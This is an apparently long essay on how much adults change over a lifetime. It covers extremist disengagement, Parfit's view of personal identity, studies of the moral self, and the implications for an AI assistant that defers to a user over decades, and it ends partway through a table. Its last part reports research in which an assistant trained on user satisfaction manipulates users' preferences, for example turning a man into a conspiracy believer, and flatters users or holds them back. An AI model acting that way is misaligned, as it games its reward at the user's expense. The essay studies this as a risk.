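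No one knows what share of violent extremists eventually disengage, because no study has followed a representative group of them for life. Van Ginkel and Entenmann estimated that about 30% of the EU's foreign fighters had returned by 2016, but some of them may have intended to keep fighting at home.

Reoffending figures are more precise, but they cover only people the authorities caught. *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (Andrew Silke and John Morrison, 2020) discusses 196 people released from prison in England and Wales between 2013 and 2019 after terrorism-related convictions, six of whom (3%) were later convicted of another terrorism offence. For *Overblown* (2020), Thomas Renard traced 557 people in Belgium with terrorism convictions since 1990 and found that fewer than 5% had returned to terrorist activity.

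These rates are far below those for ordinary crime, but the comparison overstates the difference because ordinary reoffending figures include any new crime, while these include only terrorism. Many of the British prisoners had also been free for only a few years, often under close supervision.

In *Returning to the Fight* (2021), Mary Beth Altier, Emma Leonard Boyle and John Horgan studied 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism and found that returning after leaving was relatively common. Their method counts someone who drifts away from an armed group and rejoins it a year later, which conviction records would miss. But people who write memoirs are unusual, so the study can't show how often people return in general.

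The effect of programmes is also difficult to measure. In *Prevent Statistics 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025), a minister credits Prevent with helping nearly 6,000 people move away from radicalization since 2015. If 99% of people with radical ideas never act, almost all of those 6,000 would have stayed out of terrorism without help. Measuring the programme's effect would require comparing them with similar people who received no support.

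Extremist beliefs and feelings may fade more slowly than extremist behaviour. Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former American white supremacists for *Addicted to Hate* (2017). Many described hostile thoughts and reactions that returned against their will, years after they had left the movement and rejected its ideology. A questionnaire about their considered opinions would show a complete change, even though some of their immediate reactions had stayed the same.

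### Horst Mahler

Horst Mahler, a lawyer in West Berlin, defended left-wing activists in the 1960s. One of them, Beate Klarsfeld, had slapped the West German chancellor in public over his Nazi past. In 1970, at 34, Mahler co-founded the Red Army Faction, a far-left group that went on to kill more than 30 people. He trained with Palestinian militants in Jordan, and police arrested him that October. He spent most of the 1970s in prison for bank robbery and other crimes.

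In prison he turned against the group's methods. In 1975, kidnappers demanded his release in exchange for a politician, but he refused to go. He left prison in 1980 and later regained his law licence. By the late 1990s, in his sixties, he had become a prominent far-right extremist. He joined the neo-Nazi National Democratic Party in 2000, left it three years later, and received long prison sentences for denying the Holocaust and inciting hatred. He died in 2025, aged 89.

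One reading is that his values reversed. As a young man, Mahler said his cause was the welfare of people everywhere, which Schwartz calls universalism, but in old age he put the German nation above everyone else. He had once defended a Nazi-hunter, and he later denied the Holocaust. No underlying trait makes those positions equivalent, and his answers to a questionnaire on equality would probably have shown one of the largest changes in any sample.

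The other reading is that Mahler kept the same disposition and applied it to a new cause. In both periods he saw the United States as an occupying power and the German state as its instrument, and he was willing to go to prison for his cause. Mahler himself claimed continuity in 1999, when he and two other former student radicals declared that the 1968 movement had always been fighting for national liberation. But that recollection has the same weakness as converts' accounts of their former selves.

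His middle years count against a strong version of this second reading. For about two decades after he broke with the Red Army Faction, he belonged to no violent group, and for much of that time he lived as an ordinary lawyer. If a constant need for extremism had driven him, we would expect him to have acted on it sooner. The evidence best supports a mixed account, in which he largely kept his enemies and his all-or-nothing style but reversed his beliefs about who deserved equal treatment.

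At 34, Mahler was near the top of both pyramids. In his sixties he returned to extreme opinions but not to armed action, and he was later convicted for what he said and wrote. Daniel Koehler collected other cases of people who moved between hostile extremist movements in *From Traitor to Zealot* (2021), but a collection of cases can't show how often people make such moves.

### Derek Black

Derek Black, born in 1989, grew up in the American white nationalist movement. Black's father, Don Black, founded Stormfront, one of the first large white nationalist websites, and the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke was a family friend. As a child, Black ran a children's version of the site, and later hosted a radio show promoting the ideology. Eli Saslow's *Rising Out of Hatred* (2018) describes what happened next.

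In 2010 Black enrolled at New College of Florida, a small liberal college, and kept the family background quiet until another student exposed it. Many students shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jew, began inviting Black to his weekly Sabbath dinners. Another student, Allison Gornik, spent months showing Black where the evidence contradicted the movement's claims about race, crime and intelligence. In 2013, at 24, Black publicly renounced white nationalism and acknowledged the harm it had done.

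Black's change resembles Megan Phelps-Roper's departure from Westboro Baptist Church. Patient outsiders played a part in both, and both damaged family ties. Black had never used violence, so the change was entirely in opinion and legal activism.

Black's change was partly in factual beliefs. Someone who thinks other races threaten their family may stop being hostile after learning that this is false, without caring any less about their family. But Black also came to give weight to the interests of people the movement had excluded, which is a change in values. By 2024, when Black published a memoir, *The Klansman's Son*, the change had lasted 11 years since the renunciation, almost twice as long as Black had spent in the movement as an adult.

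## How much change makes someone seem a different person

Derek Black's college friends and white nationalist relatives could agree on every fact about how Black changed and still disagree about whether the old Derek was gone. Part of the difficulty is that "the same person" has two meanings. It can mean being alike, as identical twins are despite being two people, which philosophers call *qualitative identity*. It can also mean being one individual, which they call *numerical identity*. A soldier who comes home bitter and withdrawn is numerically the same person who left, even though he has changed. Philosophers ask what makes someone numerically the same over time, while psychologists study when people say that someone is no longer the same.

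### Connectedness and continuity

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that a person's identity over time consists only in links between mental states, not in any further fact such as a soul. He calls the direct links *psychological connectedness*. A person has a direct link to her past when she remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has the same belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees because she can have more or fewer of these links.

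Two stages of a life are *strongly connected* if there are at least half as many psychological links between them as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections.

Suppose Maria has 1,000 links from each day to the next, so 500 links make a strong connection. Suppose also that she loses 5% of her remaining links to any given day each year, while new experiences and plans create links to more recent days.

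| Maria's age | Links to herself ten years earlier | Links to herself at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 599 | 599 |
| 40 | 599 | 358 |
| 50 | 599 | 215 |
| 60 | 599 | 129 |
| 70 | 599 | 77 |

Maria at 70 is continuous with Maria at 20 because each ten-year step between those ages has more than 500 links. But only 77 links join the two ages directly, which is far too few for a strong connection.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, while the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory alone made someone the same person, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Continuity avoids this contradiction because it links the general to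 the boy through the officer.

How connected Maria is at 70 to herself at 20 depends on how her links fade. If half of them were permanent and the rest faded by 10% a year, as in the mixture model of trait stability, she would still have 503 links and be strongly connected, though only just. Trait studies can't show which version is more accurate, because they measure correlations between scores, not the number of links.

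On Parfit's account, continuity makes Maria one person throughout, provided that nobody else, such as a perfect copy, is continuous with her in the same way. But he argues that when she thinks about her future, connectedness and continuity should matter to her, rather than identity itself. Over 50 years, the connectedness may be slight. His earlier essay *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) contrasts such matters of degree with the common belief that any future person must be either us or someone else.

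### The Russian nobleman

Parfit uses a story to show how this could affect what people owe one another. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he explains. If he loses them, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man who remains is his "corrupted later self".

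In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, anyone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. But his wife might think she made the promise to the young man she married, and that the man now asking has no power to cancel it. She might feel she has obligations to two different people.

Parfit uses the story of the young and the old Russian to make an argument about promises and loyalty. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, points out that Parfit does not claim that they are numerically two men, although other philosophers often cite the case as if it supported that claim.

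### Objections to Parfit's account

Some philosophers object that identity does not come in degrees. Reid and his contemporary Joseph Butler held that a future person either is Maria or isn't. Parfit can accept this, because he claims that the psychological links come in degrees and that these links are what matter.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns obligations. Debts, marriages and property belong to whole people, and the law doesn't reduce a debt because the borrower has changed. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit's conclusions about concern for one's own future don't have the implications he drew from them for moral theory. If that is right, the wife can accept everything Parfit says about connectedness and still treat her husband as the man she made the promise to.

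*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that Parfit's case is more complex than he supposes and that his view might be far harder to live by than he allows. One complication is who owns the land. If the older man is too different from the younger one to cancel his promise, then by the same reasoning it is unclear what authority the younger man has to give away estates that the older one would otherwise own.

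Another objection is that people can authorise their own change. A woman who enters a convent or starts therapy may want her priorities to change. If they do, she loses some links to her earlier self, but she has also carried out one of that self's most important intentions. Counting only the lost links would understate how connected she is to that self. The Russian, by contrast, foresaw a change in himself and refused his consent to it.

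Accepting a change afterwards is different from authorising it beforehand. In a *Neuroethics* symposium on Tobia's later work, Jennifer Rowe asks whether people would be more willing to see a brain-injured man as the same person if he consciously embraced his new character. The middle-aged Russian presumably embraces his new opinions, which is what his younger self feared. The symposium also covers a problem for advance directives, the instructions people write about their future medical care. If a directive stopped being valid once the person was "no longer themselves", it would be useless in the cases people write it for.

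Perhaps the most practical objection is that nobody can count the links. A man's love for his wife might be one link or thousands, depending on how finely we divide it, so "half the usual number" has no definite meaning. Parfit concedes that there are many ways to count and that some links should weigh more than others, especially those that distinguish one person from another. We can still say that Maria at 70 has fewer links to herself at 20 than to herself at 69, but in harder cases the answer depends on how we weight the links. The older Russian probably remembers his youth, speaks the same languages and loves the same woman, so he may have kept well over half of his links even though he has lost the few he called essential.

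### Moral traits count for more than memory

Psychologists have measured how much different mental changes make someone seem a different person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American adults. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They rated how strongly they disagreed that he was "still Jim", from 1 to 7. The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

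In another study, participants imagined pills that each removed a single trait. In a third, participants imagined meeting a 65-year-old friend they had last seen when the friend was 25. They rated each change from 0 (no effect on who the person is) to 100 (a complete change).

| What changes | Pill (209 people) | Old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61 | 62 |
| Other personality traits | 52 | 45 |
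| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Basic thinking skills | not tested | 38 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |

Participants thought that a friend who had become racist (74) or cruel (71) had changed far more than one who had become shy (48) or had come to hate gardening (19). Losing some memories also mattered a great deal, chiefly those connected with other people. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53, compared with 22 for memories of commuting. The rarer participants thought a change was, the less they thought it affected the friend's true self, which does not fit Parfit's suggestion that distinctive links should weigh more.

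Moral improvements also counted as large changes. The seven unfavourable moral changes in the old friend, such as becoming selfish, average 65, and the seven favourable ones, such as becoming generous, average 60. That five-point gap is much smaller than the gap between moral traits and other personality traits. *Investigating the Moral Self* similarly reports that moral change in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did. It also reports that people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy gave moral traits less extra weight, or none.

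Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people thought changes in widely shared moral beliefs, such as beliefs about murder, affected identity more than changes in controversial ones, such as beliefs about abortion. Someone who changes sides on a disputed political question may therefore seem much the same to most people.

These studies did not ensure that the changes they compared were equally large. Losing one's entire conscience is a bigger change than losing the memory of a commute, and nobody knows how many standard deviations participants had in mind when they imagined a friend becoming "cruel". The results show which kinds of change people take seriously, but not how much moral change has the same effect as a given change in sociability.

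### What families of patients report

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked 248 people about real changes in a patient they knew. They recruited the participants through online support groups, and most were women describing a husband or partner. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour early; Alzheimer's disease; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys control of the muscles but usually affects the mind much less.

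| Average rating | ALS (58) | Alzheimer's disease (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Still the same person underneath" (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Depth of the changes (0 to 100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so general disability can't explain the differences in the other rows. Combined scores on the four identity questions were 1.54 SD worse for frontotemporal dementia than for ALS, and 0.45 SD worse than for Alzheimer's disease. Even so, when relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia were asked whether the patient was still the same person underneath, their average answer was in the middle of the scale.

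Strohminger and Nichols also asked how much each patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on 15 others, such as curiosity and humour. In a statistical model of all three diseases, moral change strongly predicted perceived loss of identity (a standardised coefficient of .73, where 0 means no relationship). Language problems predicted it weakly (.15), and memory loss and change in the other 15 traits barely predicted it.

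The result for memory is less certain among the Alzheimer's patients alone. The coefficient for memory loss was .28, which was not statistically significant, compared with .52 for moral change. But a group of 114 is too small to rule out a moderate effect of memory loss. The same relatives also rated moral change and loss of identity at the same time. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may rate her husband as less loyal because of that feeling. The study therefore shows a strong association but can't establish that moral change comes first.

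### Changes for the better and for the worse

Phineas Gage was an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848. His friends said afterwards that he was "no longer Gage", and philosophers often cite him as proof that a large enough change seems to end a person's identity. Tobia suspected that the direction of the change mattered too. He gave each of 140 people one of two versions of the story, in which either a kind Phineas becomes cruel or a cruel Phineas becomes kind.

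On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average rating was 3.26 when a man became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a difference of 0.36 SD. Both averages are closer to "the same person" than to "a different person".

Tobia then tested the Russian nobleman story on another 140 people. In the reversed version, the young man opposes socialism and wants to keep the land, but later wants to give it to the peasants. Participants were more inclined to see the older man as a different person in Parfit's original (3.63) than in the reversed version (2.85), a difference of 0.40 SD. But the answer options combined the question of identity with whether the wife must keep her promise, so anyone who wanted the peasants to get the land had a reason to call the older man a different person in the original and the same person in the reversed version.

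People judge themselves in a similar way. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 adults to imagine 40 of their own characteristics changing. Participants rated each change from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). Changes for the worse averaged 50, and improvements averaged 27. When the study didn't specify whether the change was for better or worse, moral changes again had the highest average (63) and changes in memories the lowest (26).

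In further studies, Molouki and Bartels found that the effect of a change on people's sense of self also depended on their expectations and wishes. A change for the worse was highly disruptive when people expected to improve, but less so when they expected to get worse. Changes that people wanted were less disruptive than changes they did not want. These results support the objection that people can authorise their own change, at least as an account of how people think.

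### Two people, or one person who has changed

None of this proves that people think a drastic moral change replaces one individual with another. When someone says "She's not the same person I used to know", the speaker usually means one woman who has changed. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested this in two experiments with preregistered predictions, reported in *One—But Not the Same*.

They repeated the Phineas story and analysed answers from 268 people. The difference between the two versions was nearly the same as Tobia's (0.39 SD). But they also asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two characters who debate the case. When Phineas became cruel, 92% of participants answered "one", and when he became kind, 93% did.

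Their second experiment, with 171 people, repeated the brain transplant scenario. Participants again disagreed most that the patient was "still Jim" when he had no conscience, but the difference between losing conscience and losing memory was half the original size (0.29 SD instead of 0.58) and not statistically significant. Schwenkler and colleagues warn against calling this a failed replication. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from no difference to one slightly larger than the original. About nine in ten participants again counted only one person in the story, whether or not he had kept his conscience.

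Other researchers accept that moral change matters but explain it differently. In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) propose that a feature matters more to identity when people believe it causes many of a person's other features. Conscience would then matter because people think many other features depend on it. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose varied a person's moral character and purpose separately, for instance in a story about an injured hacker of bad character. In their three studies, only purpose directly affected judgments of identity.

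In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe discusses Tobia's finding using the idea that some concepts have both a descriptive and an evaluative sense. A husband with dementia may still be the man his wife married in the descriptive sense, but no longer be who he truly was in the evaluative sense. If so, a family who say "That isn't Dad any more" are making a serious claim about his character without denying that he still owns his house.

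### Expecting to stay the same

The Russian expected his ideals to fade, but most people seem to expect little change in themselves. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked participants how much they had changed over the past ten years, would change over the next ten, or both. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They were also willing to pay too much for future opportunities to enjoy things they currently liked.

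Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves rather than data about actual change. People who exaggerate how much they have changed would produce the same gap even if their predictions were perfect.

Uncertainty about direction can also produce a gap between predicted and reported change. Suppose a woman scores 50 on extraversion and is equally likely to be at 40 or 60 in ten years. Her best single guess is 50, so she predicts no change. Ten years later she will correctly report a change of 10 points, although her prediction involved no illusion.

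Researchers also disagree about what repeated measurements of the same people show. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) write that their 2019 study followed a sample of American adults and found that most either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that the analysis focused on average trends, which can hide individual differences. The dispute concerns life satisfaction, so it doesn't settle how well people predict their own values or personality.

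If people do underestimate how much they will change, few will make arrangements like the Russian's. The lack of such arrangements is then weak evidence that people would want their later wishes to override their earlier ones, because many may never have imagined that the two would conflict.

### Why the size of a trait change is a poor guide

The largest gains in Project Talent were in responsibility, consideration for others and calmness. Most people expect and want these improvements, so probably few friends would say that the teenager they knew had become a different person. But a considerate man who becomes callous after a brain injury may seem like a stranger to his family, even if his scores change less.

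Broad trait scores also mix moral and non-moral content. Two women's agreeableness scores could fall by the same amount, one because she has started to speak bluntly and the other because she has started to enjoy humiliating people. A large fall in extraversion might mean only that someone now prefers quiet evenings. The moral content and direction of a change are therefore a better guide to whether others will see a loss of identity than its size in standard deviations. Nobody has yet tested this directly by asking friends to judge real changes of known size.

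Whether a change is for the better or worse also depends on who is judging. Many of Derek Black's college friends would call the change an improvement, while a committed white nationalist would call it a corruption, much as the young Russian described his future self. A trustee who concludes that a client's present wishes are no longer hers because he thinks she has become a worse person may be relying more on his own values than on evidence about her identity.

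## How many adults cross a given line, and what that means for an AI assistant that serves them for decades

People who disagree about whether a client has become someone else can still agree on a measurable line, such as a change of one standard deviation (SD) in a trait, and ask how many adults cross it. Long-running studies seldom publish that number, and most report correlations instead, so readers have to work it out themselves.

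### From a correlation to a share of people

Suppose everyone takes the same test twice, years apart, and we express each score in SDs from the group's average. Both sets of scores then have a variance (the square of the SD) of 1. If the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of people's changes is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, because the more closely the second scores follow the first, the smaller the differences are. The SD of the changes is the square root of that:

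SD of changes = √(2(1 − ρ))

With a correlation of .75, this gives √.50, or 0.71. A change of one full SD is 1.41 times as large. On a bell curve, about 16% of people are further than that from the middle, about 8% on each side.

| Correlation between the two tests | SD of changes | Move more than 0.5 SD | Move more than 1 SD | Move more than 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | 0.45 | 26% | 2.5% | almost nobody |
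| .75 | 0.71 | 48% | 16% | 0.5% |
| .50 | 1.00 | 62% | 32% | 5% |
| .31 | 1.17 | 67% | 39% | 9% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 72% | 48% | 16% |

The correlation of .31 is the corrected 50-year average from Project Talent. The last row shows what would happen if the first score did not predict the second at all. Even then, only about half of people would move by more than one SD, because many would land near their old score by chance.

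The share of people who count as having changed depends as much on where we draw the line as on the correlation. At a correlation of .75, nearly half of people move by more than half a standard deviation, but only one in 200 moves by more than two. Writers could therefore cite the same study as evidence that people change a great deal or that they hardly change.

The calculation assumes that the group's average and spread stay the same and that changes follow a bell curve, but averages often shift over long periods. If the average rises by half an SD and the correlation is .75, 26% of people cross the one-SD line instead of 16%, nearly all of them upwards.

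Assuming a bell curve causes larger errors when change is rare and drastic. If 90% of people did not change at all and the other 10% got new scores unrelated to their old ones, the correlation would be .90, and the formula would give fewer than one person in 100,000 who changes by more than two SD. The true share would be 1.6%. The formula is therefore useful for estimating how many people change moderately, but researchers have to count cases to find out how many undergo something like a conversion.

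### Twelve years of Dutch values

In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues analysed, people's scores on a typical value correlated .44 with their scores 12 years later. By the formula, this implies that 34% of people moved by more than one SD. Some of that movement is measurement error, and the estimate depends heavily on how much.

To allow roughly for measurement error, we can divide the correlation by the one-year correlation between the first two rounds (.53). This raises it to .83 and lowers the share of people who moved by more than one SD to 9%. Using the average of the panel's two one-year correlations instead gives .82 and 10%. The other correction, which is based on how well each scale's items agree, gives a correlation of about .65 and a share of 23%.

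The true figure is probably between 9% and 23%, because the first correction removes some real change, such as the change in a man who became a father between the two rounds, and the second still counts passing moods as change.

Correcting for error also lowers the line. Error spreads scores out, so an SD of error-free scores is smaller than an SD of questionnaire scores. If reliability is .53, the error-free SD is 0.73 times as large. The 9% estimate uses this smaller SD as the line. If the line stays at one SD of questionnaire scores, only about 2% of people cross it.

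### Several traits at once

A rule that flags anyone who crosses the one-SD line on any Big Five trait will flag many people, though few people would notice a change in just one trait. If 15.7% of people cross the line on each trait, and changes in one trait are unrelated to changes in another, then .843⁵, or about 43%, stay within it on all five. The other 57% cross it on at least one trait. About 18% cross it on two or more, and only one person in 10,000 crosses it on all five.

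In practice, traits tend to change together. Someone who becomes calmer often becomes more conscientious too, so the same people tend to cross several lines. If changes in all five traits were perfectly correlated, the share would fall back to 16%, so the real figure lies somewhere between 16% and 57%.

### Rates for different kinds of change

The table combines these calculations with the counts of religious change, extremism and dementia. For adult traits, it uses the correlations that Schimmack's model of the German panel implies. The upper figure for 40 years allows for slow change in the "permanent" part of a trait.

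| Kind of change | Population and period | Share who change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 SD on one given trait | German adults, 10 years | 15% to 23% | moderate, with only three questions per trait |
| More than 1 SD on one given trait | German adults, 40 years | 17% to 32% | low, extrapolated from 12 years of data |
| More than 1 SD on one given trait | Americans first tested at 16, 50 years | 39%, or about 46% with a typical average gain | moderate |
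| More than 1 SD on one given value | Dutch adults, 12 years | 9% to 23% | moderate to low |
| Value profile correlates below .47 with the earlier one | Dutch adults, 12 years | 25% | moderate, but includes measurement error |
| Change of religious identity after 30 | Americans, from 30 to 80 | about 10% | low, based on people's memories |
| Leaving to fight in Syria or Iraq | EU residents, about 2011–2015 | 0.8 per 100,000 | low as a guide to extremist action in general |
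| Dementia | Americans who reach 55 | 4% by 75, 20% by 85, 42% by 95 | fairly high for the diagnosis, low for change of character |

These rows can't be added up, because they cover different countries and periods, and the same person can appear in several of them. Someone who develops Alzheimer's disease, for example, will probably also cross the line on conscientiousness. If 10% of a group change religion and 20% develop dementia, the share who experience at least one is between 20% and 30%, depending on the overlap.

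The rows also differ in whom they include. The trait and value rows compare two dates, so they leave out anyone who changed a great deal at 45 and had changed back by 60. The dementia row includes everyone who has developed the condition by a given age. No row shows how many people have friends who would call them a different person, because no study has measured that in the general population.

### What the rates mean for deference

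Suppose a woman of 30 gives an AI assistant authority over her diary, her money and her letters, and it still serves her at 80. One possible reason for it to do as she asks at 80 is that she is the same person who gave it the authority. This is identity-based deference. How often the assistant would doubt that a user is the same person depends on how much change is enough to raise the doubt. If a change of one standard deviation in any trait were enough, it might have reason to doubt more than half of its users, many of them because they had become calmer or more responsible. If only dementia counted, it would come to doubt 4% of users who had reached 55 by the time they were 75, and 42% by the time they were 95. If the user had to have literally become someone else, it would doubt almost no one, since about nine in ten people judge that even a character who undergoes drastic moral change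 in a story is still the same person.

The woman at 80 is also owed respect as an adult deciding about her own life, whoever she was at 30. A new assistant would owe her the same respect on its first day. Doubts about whether she is still the same person therefore matter most when she tried earlier in life to restrict her later choices, or when the assistant relies on old records to guess what she wants.

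*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Four simple rules would handle her request differently.

| Rule | What happens when Alice asks for fast food |
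|---|---|
| Always follow present wishes | The assistant orders it. |
| Follow a past snapshot of her wishes | The assistant refuses. |
| Question her authority if she has too few links to her earlier self | The assistant orders it, since a change of diet leaves most links intact. |
| Accept changes she chose or endorses | It depends on how she came to change her mind. |

### Always following present wishes

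An assistant that does what its users now ask serves most people in the table of rates well. A man who left the Catholic Church at 45 does not want it to arrange a Catholic funeral for him just because he was devout at 30. Doing what the user now asks fails people whose illness has damaged their judgement, such as a man with frontotemporal dementia who starts giving his savings to strangers. It also fails people like Alice and Parfit's Russian nobleman, who foresee a change in themselves and want protection from it.

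An assistant should refuse to help plan an attack whether or not the user has always wanted to carry one out. The reason to refuse has little to do with a change in the user's identity, so people who become violent extremists are not another exception.

Another problem arises if developers train the assistant to maximise the user's satisfaction over time, judging each moment by what the user wants then. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the assistant shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still objects, and every later one scores +100, because by then he approves. After three rounds the total is +100, so the highest-scoring strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

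The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the changed person is on average easier to satisfy, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always score higher by changing the person. An assistant that serves someone for decades has plenty of time to make up for the initial loss in score.

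Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem. Clickbait raises a user's interest today but reduces their trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it. The proof concerns systems that developers train to maximise a score, so it does not show that an assistant which simply carries out requests would try to change anyone.

### Following a past snapshot

An assistant that ignored every later change in a user's values would fail anyone who has matured, recovered or left a movement, though it might seem to have no incentive to influence people. If an assistant had held to Derek Black's views at 20, it would have kept working for white nationalism after Black renounced it. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those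 habits at a time when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

A snapshot of someone's values also doesn't remove the incentive to influence him. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves that ambition pushes him to become one, and he hates it. The assistant keeps pushing because it doesn't take his new view into account.

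Researchers at Google DeepMind have modelled how such an assistant could hold its user back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose surroundings keep changing and who adapt their values to keep up. At each step, three things happen:

- The user closes a share *w* of the gap between their values and those that suit their surroundings.
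- The assistant closes a share *λ* of the gap between its picture of the user and the user's real values.
- The assistant's influence pulls the user back towards that picture by a share *α* of the gap.

If the surroundings change at a steady speed, the user ends up trailing them by a constant distance:

lag in steps = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

With *w* at .05, a user the assistant does not influence (*α* = 0) trails by 20 steps. With the model's standard settings of .1 for both *α* and *λ*, the lag doubles to 40 steps. If the influence is five times stronger, the lag grows to 120, but it falls back to 40 if the assistant also updates its picture of the user five times faster. An assistant that keeps this picture current therefore adds much less to the user's lag.

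The model also produces what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Simulated users rely on the assistant as long as it agrees with them, so they keep using it even when both have fallen far behind their surroundings.

These results come from equations and simulations, with no data on real people, and a simulation step has no fixed length in months or years. The model scores people by how well their values fit their surroundings, so a dissenter counts as badly adapted, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be a moral duty. The simulated assistant can pull users only towards their own past, so the model can't show what happens when an assistant pushes someone towards something new.

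### Questioning authority below a threshold

Parfit's threshold for a strong connection, half of the usual day-to-day links, works badly as a test of a person's authority, and he did not offer it as one. In one version of Maria's case, she loses 5% each year of her remaining links to any given day. If her assistant started work when she was 20 and used this test, it would start to question her authority at 34, when fewer than half of the original links were left, though nothing unusual had happened to her. In the other version, where half of her links are permanent, it would never question her authority.

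The assistant could instead compare Maria with herself a year earlier. She would then always have about 950 of 1,000 links and would never cross the threshold. But a man who moved gradually towards a violent movement over 20 years would never cross it either.

A threshold puts people who have changed a great deal for the better, such as Megan Phelps-Roper, below the line because it counts lost links whether or not the person is glad to have lost them. It could also put a man with amnesia below the line when his character is intact, although most people think moral traits matter more than memory to who someone is. It also doesn't specify what to do once someone is below the line. Maria at 20 can't give new instructions, so somebody else would have to decide for Maria at 34.

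### Accepting changes a person chose or endorses

People find a change less disruptive to their sense of self when they wanted it, so a rule that accepts wanted changes fits how people think. But choosing a change beforehand is a very different test from endorsing it afterwards.

It is easy to get someone's approval for a change afterwards, because the person has already changed. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad he learned "the truth". In a variant of Alice's story, the assistant learns during training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the result. Carroll and colleagues conclude that an assistant judged only by the user's final opinion can influence the user without limit. They suggest this may help explain why current chatbots flatter people, since developers often train them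 on ratings people give after reading the answer.

A rule that people must choose a change beforehand excludes most real change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which preferences change: adapting to circumstances, drifting, learning, reflecting and deciding to change. Only the last clearly involves a choice in advance. A strict version of the rule would fail the many people whose priorities shift between 25 and 45 without their planning it. Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, transform people in ways they cannot judge until they have had them.

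When a change comes from learning, an assistant can consider what the earlier person would have wanted with the same information. This works for the part of Derek Black's change that followed from evidence about race and crime, but not when the values themselves change. Tan and colleagues point out that someone whose values have drifted is no better informed than before, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to prefer the new values or the old.

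*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sets a higher standard, which is that a person's values should develop coherently, from accurate beliefs, without manipulation, and in ways the person approves of on reflection. It also distinguishes four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and basic values. These layers help in interpreting Alice's requests. If she wants a burger late one evening, a momentary want has overridden a commitment, and her values may not have changed. If she has asked for burgers every week for a year and says she would rather enjoy her food than live longer, she has probably given up the commitment.

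Their proposal is theoretical, and they acknowledge a difficulty with it. Asking people about their preferences helps to shape the answers. In classic experiments, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. An assistant that asks "Are you giving up on your health?" may get a different answer from one that asks "Would you like to relax your diet?"

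### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1% of an assistant's 10,000 users have changed radically, and the assistant has a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Changed radically | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
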